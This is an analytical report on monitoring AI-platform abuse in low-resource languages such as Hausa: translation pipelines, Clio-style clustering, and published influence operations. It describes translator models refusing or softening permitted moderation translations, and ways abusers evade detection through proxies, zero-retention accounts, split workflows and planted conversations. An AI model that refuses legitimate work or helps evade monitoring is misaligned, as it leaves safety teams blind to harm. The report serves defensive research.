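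Developers of translation software don't always check whether a translation loses offensive or threatening content. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, distinguish "added toxicity", where the translation is more offensive than the original, from "deleted toxicity", where it is less offensive. They tested only for added toxicity because, in their experience, translation users mind it more. A trust and safety team has more reason to worry about deleted toxicity, since it can turn a threat into an ordinary sentence.

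Developers usually train English classifiers on text written by English speakers, which differs from machine-translated English. A classifier that learned to spot threats by their swearing may miss a threat if the translation leaves the swearing out.

Finally, someone who reads only English judges the flagged message from its translation. The worst errors at this stage are mistranslations that read fluently, because they look fine to an English reader. Alastruey and colleagues describe a Swedish sentence about a cucumber that became "One of the tomatoes grew bigger", and another in which 5 euros became 5 dollars. A changed currency could mislead a reviewer about which country a scam targets. These examples come from tests of translation software, so they don't show how often moderators meet such errors.

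A reviewer who relies on translation can also make a classifier worse, even if the classifier works in the original language. Suppose the classifier flags a real threat in Hausa, but the reviewer sees a softened translation and marks the flag as a false positive. The company's records now understate the classifier's precision. If staff respond by making it less sensitive, it will miss more threats.

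Showing the reviewer a second translation from a different system would expose some errors, because the two versions would disagree. The translation system could also mark low-confidence words. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test set for South Asian languages, similarly required its human translators to flag any phrase they couldn't translate, and it told them not to remove harmful intent.

### How the losses add up

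Suppose users send 1,000 harmful messages in Hausa. The system identifies the language correctly in 90% of them, translation keeps the harm in 85% of those, and the classifier catches 80% of what remains:

1,000 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 612

Each step seems fairly accurate on its own, but together they miss 388 of 1,000 harmful messages. Even a perfect classifier would catch only 765, because the other 235 never reach it in a form it could recognise as harmful.

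This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently. In particular, the classifier must catch translated messages at the same 80% rate that the team measured on its test messages. If English speakers wrote those test messages, the rate for translations could be lower. At 60%, the system would catch 459 messages.

The same messages also tend to cause trouble at every step. Suppose half of the 1,000 are in standard Hausa and half are in slang mixed with English:

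| Messages | Language identified | Harm kept in translation | Classifier catches | Caught, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Hausa | 98% | 95% | 90% | 419 |
| Slang mixed with English | 82% | 75% | 70% | 215 |

Averaged over the two groups, the rates at the three steps are still 90%, 85% and 80%, and the total of 634 is close to the earlier total. But the system catches 84% of the harmful messages in standard Hausa and only 43% of those in slang. Outsiders mostly write standard, machine-translated Hausa, so this system would be much better at catching them than Hausa speakers.

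### The main experiment

The most direct comparison of the two approaches is *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities. They gathered ten datasets of human-written posts and comments in 17 languages, which people had labelled as toxic or harmless. They tested 27 combinations of translators and classifiers, with and without translation, and mainly measured how well a system ranked toxic texts above harmless ones. A score of 0.5 again means chance.

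For 16 of the languages, they had classifiers that could read the language but had learned from a different kind of text, such as social media posts when the test used video comments. Translating into English first did better in 13 of the 16. Seven languages had a classifier trained on the same kind of text as the test, and there translation won in only three (Amharic, German and Turkish). Some of the results were:

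| Language | Original text, classifier trained on similar text | Original text, classifier trained on other text | Translated into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | none available | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Portuguese | none available | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Levantine Arabic | none available | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Telugu | none available | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Malayalam | none available | 0.38 | 0.45 |

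Russian shows the pattern well. Translation beat a general classifier, but lost to one trained on similar Russian comments.

However, only nine of the 13 wins are convincing. In the other four (Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu), both approaches scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. All four languages come from a single dataset, so its labels may not match what the classifiers were meant to detect. If the labels were reversed, the other approach would have won. None of the nine convincing wins is in a language with little digital text. Thai has the least of the nine, with about 36 million documents in the web collection that the researchers used for comparison, while Telugu has 2.8 million.

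The comparison also favoured translation because the researchers took the best pairing of translator and classifier for each language, which gave translation more chances to get a high score. But when they used one multilingual classifier for both approaches, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages, so the extra choice of classifiers probably explains little of the result.

Translation helped more in languages with more web text and better translation quality. The researchers acknowledge that relying on translation could widen the gap between large and small languages. Amharic is a puzzling exception because it had the least web text of the 17 languages, yet translation scored 0.99, compared with 0.88 for the best classifier reading Amharic directly. The translator was Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, so I'd want somebody to repeat this result before a company relied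 on it.

Translating first also helped in fact-checking, a different task. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) reports that a Llama model judged claims correctly 17.89% of the time in Romanian, 50.53% after machine translation into English, and 80% on English originals. Translation closed about half of the gap between Romanian and English. A Qwen model that scored 34.21% in Romanian gained only about eight points. Translation helps most when a model is much weaker in the original language than in English.

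*Translate, then Detect* also compared ordinary classifiers with a language model acting as a judge. In six of seven low-resource languages, the judge was more accurate on translated text than on the original. An ordinary English classifier beat the judge on the same translations, again in six of the seven. The only judge tested was Llama 3.1 8B, so these results may not hold for larger models or for guard models built for the task.

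### Translators that refuse

A general-purpose language model may refuse to translate a hateful or threatening message. If the pipeline passes a refusal such as "I can't help with that" to the English classifier, the classifier will score it as harmless, and the original message will go unflagged.

Telling a model to preserve offensive language may make it more likely to refuse to translate. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 8% of requests to translate two collections of user-written text when the prompt included translation guidelines, and refused less often without them. The researchers suspect that the guideline to keep profanity caused the difference.

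Astroware found that its software had stored a Swahili refusal as a harmless training example because it searched only for English refusal phrases. The company now uses an encoder to compare each translation's meaning with that of 16 standard refusals. Refusals scored 0.85 to 0.95 for similarity and genuine translations 0.40 to 0.61, so a cut-off of 0.72 separates them well. A monitor translating into English could use the same check, and it should send refused messages to a reviewer because a refusal is a sign of possible harm. Altered meaning is harder to detect than a refusal, and *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* warns that safety-trained translators may change what a harmful request means instead of refusing it.

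*Translate, then Detect* describes an attempt to prevent refusals by giving Llama 3.1 8B further training on translation examples. Its refusal rate fell in every language. When people checked a sample of texts that the original model had apparently refused, the retrained model had translated all of them. Toxicity detection improved in 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with more text, but got worse in some low-resource languages. Reducing refusals therefore did not necessarily make the model better at translating low-resource languages.

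### What correction buys

*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much careful correction can improve translations of harmful text. To build their test set, the researchers used software to translate English prompts, then had a language model list the errors and rate whether each translation still served its purpose. The model rewrote translations that scored too low. Human annotators then reviewed and corrected the results, with instructions not to soften the harm.

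Ning and colleagues then examined samples in Bengali and Malay. Plain translation by a language model had errors in 71% of the Bengali items and 36% of the Malay ones. After the full process, the rates were 12% and 3%, but the study does not separate the annotators' contribution from that of the model's own corrections. Not every error removed the harmful meaning, since the guidelines also covered details such as local currency and phone numbers. The translations were also from English, which is usually the harder direction for a small language.

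A company with millions of live translations can have people correct only a sample, but it can turn the recurring mistakes into a glossary for the translator. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) describes a related method, in which people help choose the examples that guide the model. The method preserved more of the harmful language when translating Singlish into Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

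### The weakest languages

Translation quality varies widely among languages labelled "low-resource." For *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) asked speakers to rate translations from English by three commercial models. Hausa translations scored 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, while translations into Fongbe, which has about 2.3 million speakers, scored 1.0 to 2.2. The speakers rated 50 sentences per model, but the difference is too large to be due to sampling chance.

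Automatic quality scores may not reveal poor translations. Qwen2.5-7B got the highest Fongbe score on COMET, a widely used measure, even though its output overlapped least with the reference translations. Those references were also poor, and one sentence labelled as Fongbe was in Chinese. A company that chose its Fongbe translator by COMET score could pick the worst one.

Translation into English should be easier than translation out of it, because the model only has to understand the small language, not write it. Alastruey and colleagues report that their system doubles the number of languages that models understand "sufficiently well", from about 200 to over 400. They also report what they call non-trivial results when translating from 1,600 languages. Non-trivial results are a low bar for a monitor, which needs to tell a threat from a joke. Much of the testing in the smallest languages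 used the Bible, whose style is very different from that of chat messages.

### Reading the original instead

The same project produced OmniTOX, a toxicity classifier that works on the original text. It combines an encoder that covers 1,600 languages with a small classifier. Its ranking score averaged 0.86 across 30 languages, but scores for individual languages ranged from 0.66 to 0.97. A version trained only on English and Spanish still averaged 0.82, which suggests a good encoder can make up for a lot of missing labels. Nobody has checked the other 1,570 or so languages, because labelled data doesn't exist for them.

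OmniTOX avoids translation errors, but it detects toxicity rather than fraud, and it classifies one sentence at a time, so it would miss a scam that unfolds over a conversation. Its scores also come from different data than those in *Translate, then Detect*, so comparing the two sets of scores doesn't show which approach is better.

Translated training data can also cause strange errors in guard models that read the original text. When Astroware translated only its harmful examples, an early version of HaloGuard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". To correct this, the company added harmless examples in every language. Covering many languages does not guarantee accuracy either. Sabadin and colleagues cite SEAHateCheck, a 2026 test of South-East Asian languages, which found the lowest accuracy in Tagalog and persistent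 trouble with implied hate.

### Choosing between them

A company can also use both approaches and flag a conversation if either one does. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 Hausa conversations are harmful, that translation catches 61 of them and a direct classifier catches 50, and that each wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. If their errors are unrelated, using both would catch about 80 harmful conversations instead of the 61 caught by translation alone, but would raise false positives from 198 to about 392. The real gain would probably be smaller, since a new code word can defeat both.

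The best way to choose is to run both approaches on a few hundred messages that speakers of the language wrote and labelled. The company should set them to flag the same share of harmless messages, then compare how much harm each one catches:

| Result | What to use |
|---|---|
| A classifier trained on similar text in the language catches more | Direct classification |
| No direct classifier does well, and translations keep the harm | Translation |
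| Each approach catches harm that the other misses, and reviewers can handle the extra flags | Both |
| Neither catches much | Neither on its own; treat the language as unmonitored until people who read it can help |

Without a labelled set, two speakers of the language can compare 100 harmful messages with their English translations and count the translations that no longer convey the harm. If there are 40, even a perfect English classifier would catch only about 60% of such messages, give or take ten percentage points because the sample is small. The company would then need a better translator or a classifier that works on the original language.

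## How can a lab find coordinated abuse in a language nobody on the team reads?

A classifier usually checks one conversation at a time, in the original language or in translation, so it can miss a campaign spread over forty accounts if each request looks harmless. Anthropic looks for such campaigns with Clio, the clustering tool that exposed the search-spam network. The company published the method in December 2024 and renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to Tamkin and colleagues' announcement.

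### From a Hausa conversation to an English cluster

Tamkin and colleagues describe a process in which staff first choose a sample of conversations, either at random or by using a model to filter them with a yes-or-no question. Before the 2024 US election, for example, staff kept only conversations about American politics or voting.

A small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in the published version) then answers set questions about each conversation, including what the user wants overall, which languages the conversation uses, and how concerning it is on a scale from 1 to 5. The model has to describe the user's request in English, in at most two sentences, without names or other proper nouns. If someone asked in Hausa for fake bank messages, the model would write a summary such as "The user asked for text messages that imitate a bank and request PINs".

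Next, an encoder called an embedding model turns each summary into 768 numbers, so that similar summaries become nearby points. An algorithm called k-means sorts the points into k groups. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats until little changes. In doing so it tries to make this total small:

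Σ ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the point for summary i, and μᵢ is the centre of the group that contains it. Staff choose k based on the sample size. Anthropic keeps the values of k secret because an abuser who knew them could estimate how much activity would escape notice by not forming a separate cluster.

A larger model then names each group. It receives 50 random summaries from the group and the 50 closest summaries from outside it, so that it can write a name that sets the group apart, such as "Generate blog spam for gambling websites". Further rounds of grouping arrange thousands of these groups under a few dozen broad headings.

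When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the system drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any cluster whose label reveals private information. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety, it skips both steps, and a small number of authorised staff can link a suspicious cluster to individual accounts and open the conversations. According to the 2024 paper, Anthropic does not ban anyone automatically because of a cluster.

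Tamkin and colleagues estimate the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations. Conversations in Hausa would probably cost somewhat more, because tokenisers split the language into more pieces, but at that price saving money is hardly a good reason for a company to leave out small languages.

### What the analyst gains and loses

Because the summaries are in English, an analyst can look through Hausa activity without knowing any Hausa. The embedding model only has to handle English, and a Hausa request should end up in the same cluster as an English request for the same thing. So should a message that mixes the two languages, provided the first model summarizes it correctly.

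The later steps depend on that condition because they use only the summary. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the model could misinterpret slang or miss sarcasm.

The ban on proper nouns protects privacy, but it also removes the name of the bank, the candidate or the village, so campaigns for two rival politicians could produce almost identical summaries. Tamkin and colleagues do not list the ban among the protections that safety runs leave out. A company could reasonably allow names in those runs, since it already restricts who sees the results.

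The answers to the question about languages also omit dialect, because the model is instructed to answer "Arabic" even if the user writes Tripolitanian Arabic. An analyst therefore cannot use the answer to send a conversation to someone who knows the dialect. Meta's reviewers had that problem with Palestinian posts.

A language with few conversations can also go unnoticed in a large cluster. Suppose a sample of a million conversations includes 1,000 in Hausa, and 30 of those ask for fake bank messages. If clusters average 100 conversations, the 30 will probably end up in a larger cluster of similar requests in English, and its label won't mention Hausa.

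Comparing each language's share of a cluster with its share of the whole sample would reveal the Hausa requests. Tamkin and colleagues divided the first share by the second in a study of ordinary use that covered about 2.3 million conversations. They found, for example, that Japanese was unusually common in conversations about care for the elderly. If the 30 Hausa requests were in a cluster of 200, Hausa would make up 15% of the cluster but only 0.1% of the sample, a ratio of 150. An analyst who sorted clusters by that ratio would see this one near the top.

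The company could also run Clio on the 1,000 Hausa conversations alone. With 50 clusters, the average size would be 20 conversations, so the 30 requests might well form their own cluster. This requires reliable language identification, because the run would exclude any Hausa conversation that the model labels as English.

### Accuracy in 15 languages

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on conversations whose topics they already knew. They listed 20 broad, harmless topics, such as financial planning, and had a version of Claude without the usual refusals divide each one into narrower subjects. Claude then wrote user requests on those subjects, varying the length, tone and language, and continued each conversation as if answering a real person. This produced 19,476 conversations, spread evenly across 15 languages.

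Clio summarised and clustered them without seeing the topics. Then the researchers gave it the list of 20 and had it assign each cluster to the best match. A conversation counted as correct if it ended up under its original topic. Clio got 94% right overall, against 5% for random guessing. The results for some of the languages were:

| Language | Conversations | Correct topic |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,354 | 95.4% |
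| Ukrainian | 1,243 | 95.2% |
| Hindi | 1,330 | 94.1% |
| Arabic | 1,294 | 93.9% |
| Afrikaans | 1,295 | 93.7% |
| Turkish | 1,357 | 93.5% |
| Georgian | 1,262 | 92.7% |

Of the 15 languages, Clio was most accurate in English and least accurate in Georgian. The gap of 2.7 percentage points is probably real, since samples of this size have a margin of error of roughly two points. Clio made about 60% more errors in Georgian than in English, but both error rates are low.

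The results are encouraging for Georgian and Armenian, which have far less digital text than English. However, the test did not include Hausa, Swahili, Amharic, Bengali, Tamil or Burmese. Afrikaans was the only tested language that developed in sub-Saharan Africa, and it is too closely related to Dutch to be a good guide to the others.

Claude also wrote the conversations it then summarised. A model is likely to write Georgian it can understand, in standard spelling and without the slang that Georgian speakers use with each other. The test therefore can't measure how much accuracy falls on text by native speakers, a drop that can be large, as it was for the classifiers in the previous sections.

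Sorting conversations into 20 topics is also easier than spotting abuse. A summary can be accurate enough to place a conversation under "banking" and still confuse a scam message with a warning about scams. In a second test on 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the analysis and the quality of the test conversations, and partly to overlap between topics.

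The published harmful-topic results are not broken down by language. An average of 84% could mean similar accuracy in all fifteen languages, or 90% in ten and 72% in the other five. For a trust and safety team, the missing figures for each language are more important than the published ones.

People also checked Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. For the 100 conversations that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, the figure was 98%. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests but tended to keep the more harmful ones. Tamkin and colleagues don't report which languages the 200 conversations were in. If few were in small languages, the result is weak evidence of how accurately Clio summarizes conversations in Hausa.

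Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the published accuracy applies only to questions about a conversation's topic, and that nobody validated questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt. A company could not rely on the 94% figure if it asked Clio whether a Hausa speaker sounded frightened.

### Where Clio and the classifiers disagree

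Clio can also reveal what a company's classifiers miss. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score how concerning each of 500,000 conversations from two weeks in late 2024 was. For each cluster, they compared the average score with the share of conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, which means that concern scores account for about half (0.71 squared) of the variation in flag rates between clusters.

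A team should look at clusters where the concern scores and the classifier flags disagree. If a cluster has high concern scores but few flags, the classifiers may be missing harm. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Clusters with many flags and low concern scores suggest false positives, which included conversations where people wanted help with their own CVs and ones where players listed the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

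Tamkin and colleagues found that the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit content, although Anthropic's rules prohibited it. The paper does not explain the failure or name the languages. The classifiers may have treated translation as harmless whatever the text contained, or they may have judged text in one of the two languages poorly. These explanations call for different fixes, and a company could tell them apart by giving the classifiers the same explicit passages in each language, both as a translation request and as an ordinary request.

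Translation is also hard to police because it is usually innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts it in a "gray zone" of requests that may or may not be abusive, depending on context. A translator of romance novels and someone preparing material for a network of fake accounts could submit the same paragraph. The user's other activity, and the activity of similar accounts, provide some of the missing context.

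This method of finding gaps has a weakness in small languages. Tamkin and colleagues treated Claude's concern scores as the truth when they looked for classifier errors. In a check on the 200 conversations, Claude's scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human scores, but the result is not broken down by language. If Claude and the classifiers both fail to understand a threat in Hausa, both will rate it as harmless. Their scores for the cluster will then agree, and nobody will have a reason to open it.

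### Signals that need no reading

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases in which Clio led staff to abusive accounts. In one, a case of search spam, many accounts asked for keywords on the same topic. In another, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. In the third, a few accounts with a large amount of suspicious traffic turned out to be reselling access to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues do not say which languages the accounts used.

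Anthropic generally doesn't ban people for a single violation of its rule against explicit content, so staff removed the role-play accounts for coordinated behaviour instead. The same approach can help when nobody on the team reads the language. If a company's rules prohibit running a network of automated accounts, it can establish a violation from how the accounts behave, without deciding what a Hausa sentence means.

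Identical prompts are the easiest sign to check. Suppose two accounts send 60-word Hausa prompts that differ in only three words, perhaps a name, an age and a town. Software can cut each prompt into all its three-word sequences and calculate what share of them the two have in common:

similarity = sequences in both prompts / sequences in either prompt

A 60-word prompt has 58 three-word sequences. Changing three scattered words alters nine of them, so the two versions share 49 of 67 distinct sequences, a similarity of 0.73. Two people who independently write to a chatbot about the same subject would normally score close to zero. The calculation works on any script, although inconsistent spelling lowers the score. In a language like Quechua, where changing an ending alters the whole word, short sequences of letters would work better than sequences of words.

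Abusers can defeat text matching by having a model rephrase every prompt. Clustering by meaning still works when the wording changes. Several of the cases that Tamkin and colleagues describe used formats that simple text matching would have missed, but Clio grouped them by their similar meanings. In Hausa, though, clustering depends on the model's summary. A company therefore benefits from running both, since text matching still works when the model handles the language poorly.

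Account records also provide evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic described tracing three campaigns of illicit distillation, training one company's model on another's answers without permission. It compared IP addresses and the technical data attached to requests, and noticed that the prompts differed from normal use in volume and structure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later campaign with nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. The operators used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and proxies that made traffic appear to come from ordinary homes.

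Operators also leave traces in the routine work around a campaign. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several social media platforms and had it extract usernames and format them for spreadsheets. An analyst can understand that code even if they can't read the campaign's posts.

Sometimes such signals are more informative than the conversations. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a studio in China that built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play the people on them. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people, whom the apps charged for messages. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges, so even a fluent reader could have gone through hundreds of chats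 without finding the fraud. Anthropic says it often disrupts accounts of this kind through broader detection of account abuse, because most of them came through known proxy networks.

However, accounts that share infrastructure may belong to different operators. Some of the fraudulent accounts in the distillation campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because one proxy service can supply many customers. Similarly, a Hausa speaker who buys a cheap login from a reseller could share the account with a fraudster and lose access when the company bans it.

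Innocent users can also look coordinated. A school class may sign up together, and mobile phone operators often put many customers behind one internet address. A team that can't read the prompts should therefore be slower to act when the accounts are old, have ordinary payment records and are active when people are normally awake.

### Similar systems at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) compares Clio with related tools that other companies have published for analysing conversations. Microsoft's is the most similar to Clio. It removes personal details from conversations about health, has a model summarise them, then groups the summaries and names the groups. OpenAI's system removes personal details and applies five classifiers, each with a fixed list of up to 333 labels. Google's ATLAS, which studies how people use Gemini in the economy,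 summarises conversations to assign them to categories.

Fixed labels make it easier to compare languages, because "share of Hausa conversations about banking" means the same thing from one month to the next. But they can't reveal a kind of fraud unknown to the people who wrote them, whereas clustering might. All three systems were designed to study ordinary use, so they don't show how these companies look for abuse. OpenAI says only that its investigators combine the company's own technology with traditional investigative methods.

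### What clustering misses

Clio finds patterns that recur across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for rare ones, such as a single example of extreme misuse. If one person used Hausa to plan an attack, their conversations would not form a cluster. A classifier or an outside report would have to catch that case, and both are already weaker in Hausa.

Clusters are also less stable than their labels suggest. According to Anthropic's appendix, two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and small differences in how Claude describes a behaviour can split one topic across several. This could be worse in a language that Claude understands poorly. If it summarises thirty versions of one Hausa prompt variously as messages about banks, phones, prizes or security, k-means may put them in different clusters. Repeating the run with several values of k and looking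 for accounts that repeatedly fall in the same cluster would reduce the problem.

Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. If someone asks for a recipe, a translation and then a batch of scam messages in one conversation, it may be grouped with recipe requests.

Cluster labels can also exaggerate harm. The naming instructions favour clear descriptions of harm, and Anthropic warns that a label may sound worse than the typical conversation in its cluster. Anthropic also found that Claude will name a problem in every conversation if the question forces it to, and advises giving the model an explicit way to answer that there is nothing notable. An English-speaking analyst could correct an exaggerated label by reading a few English transcripts. If the transcripts are in Hausa, the analyst may have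 only the label and a machine translation, possibly from the same model that made the mistake.

Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups study Claude usage through the tool. The groups never saw the conversations, so they tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. A question that works on English conversations could fail on Hausa ones in the same way, and a team without Hausa readers would find the failure just as hard to notice.

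Anthropic's safety runs in 2024 covered Claude.ai and part of the traffic from customers who connect their own software directly to Anthropic. They excluded certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations whose agreements prevent Anthropic from keeping their conversations. Better analysis of Hausa would not help find abuse in conversations that the company does not keep. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists the abuse of such zero-retention arrangements among the ways state-linked researchers evaded its controls.

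Operators may also divide the work between AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different stages of an operation. The dating-app studio, for example, used other companies' models to write suggested replies and edit profile pictures. If an operator drafts scam messages with one company's model and translates them into Hausa with another's, the first company sees no Hausa and the second sees only translation requests.

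Stronger privacy protection makes small groups harder to see. In tests on a local copy of Clio, Annamalai and colleagues showed that an outsider who plants conversations can sometimes make a cluster description reveal another user's private information. In *URANIA*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a similar system that adds random noise to put a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can affect the published results. When they moved from their weakest privacy setting to their strongest, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, and the share of topics the system recovered fell from 72% to 8%.

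Liu and colleagues could not determine which topics disappeared, but noise generally hides small groups before large ones, and conversations in Hausa would mostly form small groups. Minimum cluster sizes have a similar effect, and Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially for future research releases. The change need not weaken Anthropic's own safety runs, which don't use minimums, but outside researchers who work only from the released clusters will find it harder to see what happens in languages with few conversations.

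## What do the published influence operations show about language coverage?

OpenAI regularly describes influence operations it has found on ChatGPT. It usually names the language of the operators' prompts, the language of the material they asked for, and the audience they wanted to reach. It also rates most operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. In Category 2, an operation posts on several platforms but real users mostly ignore it. In Category 3, it reaches real communities on several platforms, and in Category 4, it gets into mainstream media.

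These are thirteen operations that the company described between June 2025 and October 2026:

| Operation | Prompts | Output | Audience | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sneer Review (June 2025) | Chinese | English, Chinese, some Urdu | Taiwan, Pakistan, United States | Category 3 at most |
| High Five (June 2025) | Not stated | English, and Tagalog mixed with English | Philippines | Category 2 |
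| VAGue Focus (June 2025) | Chinese | English | United States, Europe | Little engagement |
| Stop News (October 2025) | Russian | French, English | Africa, Britain | Category 2 |
| Nine—emdash Line (October 2025) | Not stated | English, Cantonese | Philippines, Vietnam, Hong Kong, United States | Category 2 |
| Trolling Stone (February 2026) | Russian, some English | Spanish | Argentina | Low Category 4 |
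| No Bell (February 2026) | English, some Russian | English | Sub-Saharan Africa | Low Category 4 |
| Fish Food (February 2026) | Russian | Russian, English, Spanish | Several countries | High Category 3 |
| "Cyber special operations" (February 2026) | Chinese | Work reports | Japan, Chinese dissidents | Few views on the posts OpenAI found |
| Data Center Bandwagon (June 2026) | Chinese | English, Chinese | United States | No meaningful breakout |
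| International Burke Institute (August 2026) | Russian | English, some German | Western countries | Low Category 3 |
| Dark Clark (October 2026) | Russian | Probably Spanish | Latin America | Category 5 |
| Bogus Bylines (October 2026) | Persian | English, Persian | Readers of international news sites | Nearly 100 articles placed |

Ten of the 13 operations produced material in English. A few Urdu comments, some Cantonese and some Tagalog mixed with English were the closest any came to low-resource languages. Three operations made content or plans for African countries, but OpenAI names no African language among their outputs. All 13 cases come from OpenAI, and including those from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft might add more languages.

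OpenAI reveals less about how it finds operations. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers four operations and names the first lead for only one, No Bell, which OpenAI found through a tip from Meta. Stop News was the return of a group that OpenAI had already disrupted in 2024. The Burke Institute case began with AI-generated social media posts and then expanded. Without more of this information, outsiders can't tell which detection methods work in which languages. Tips don't fully solve the language problem, because a tip from Meta depends on which languages Meta can read.

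### The Russian and Iranian campaigns of October 2026

Dark Clark is the first operation that OpenAI has rated Category 5, but its operators made only limited use of ChatGPT to write propaganda. They ran a fake research body in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented person called Mia Clark. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the center hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The local hires wrote much of what the center published, so a scan of its website for AI-written text would have found little.

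According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign content. They did use it to write some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and a few of the false claims spread far enough that fact-checkers and officials had to deny them.

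*OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes how the operators also impersonated government officials and tricked schools into holding events that they could use as anti-Ukrainian propaganda. An email inviting a school to an event might contain nothing that a classifier would flag in any language. A report explaining to a superior why somebody sent the email is far more revealing. The operators mostly wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, and a large company can hire people who read Russian much more easily than people who read most other languages.

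Huo (2026) notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the operators' updates to their bosses gave information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. People in Latin America had already seen and denied some of the false claims, but they lacked evidence of who was behind them.

The Iranian campaign, Bogus Bylines, used seven invented journalists to pitch articles about the US-Iran conflict. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under their names in roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators prompted mostly in Persian and had ChatGPT polish the articles, write pitches to editors and draft internal reports. They also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes or replies. The articles probably did more for the campaign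 than the comments. A well-edited article pitched to a small magazine looks much like ordinary freelance work.

### Operations aimed at Africa and Asia

No Bell takes its name from an article arguing that Angola's president should win the Nobel Peace Prize, which the operator said would annoy Donald Trump's team. The account probably originated in Russia. Its user wrote mainly in English but sometimes pasted in a manager's Russian-language instructions and edits.

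The articles praised Russia and criticised Ukraine, Britain and the United States. Many appeared on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no trace of him in Norwegian research records, and his photograph matched that of a law student in St Petersburg. His byline was on 53 articles, although OpenAI does not claim that ChatGPT wrote all of them. The operation's Facebook pages were much less successful, and the largest had about 3,000 followers before Meta removed it.

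Stop News had less success with French. Its operators gave ChatGPT long Russian texts, asked for video scripts, then had it translate the scripts into French for viewers in Africa. One caption contained a grammatical mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation. OpenAI concluded that somebody had transcribed the caption from the audio and that nobody with good French had checked it. The operators were publishing in a language they apparently could not proofread. A model also makes that possible in Hausa, although the operators might have more trouble judging whether the result was any good.

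The African plans in Fish Food went further. One user, linked to the Russian media network Rybar, asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for an election interference team that would recruit local agents and organise large events. Other prompts concerned the Democratic Republic of Congo, Burundi, Cameroon and Madagascar, and the most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign that anyone carried out these plans. If they had gone ahead, the local agents could have written in local languages without using AI, and an AI company would have seen only the Russian planning documents.

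Sneer Review is the only one of the 13 with output in Urdu. Its operators, probably in China, targeted Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan. They posted a TikTok video that made a false sexual accusation against her, then used ChatGPT to write shocked reactions in English and Urdu. OpenAI counted 220 generated comments and the video displayed 199, so most of the displayed comments probably came from the operation.

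High Five was a domestic campaign, which makes it unusual among the 13. OpenAI connected it to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines. The operators had ChatGPT analyse posts about Philippine politics and suggest themes for replies, then asked it for large numbers of comments praising President Marcos or attacking Vice-President Duterte. Most comments had ten words or fewer, and some mixed Tagalog and English. Language identification tools perform poorly on text like this, and a single short compliment to a president contains little that a classifier would flag.

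### Why the operators' own language gives them away

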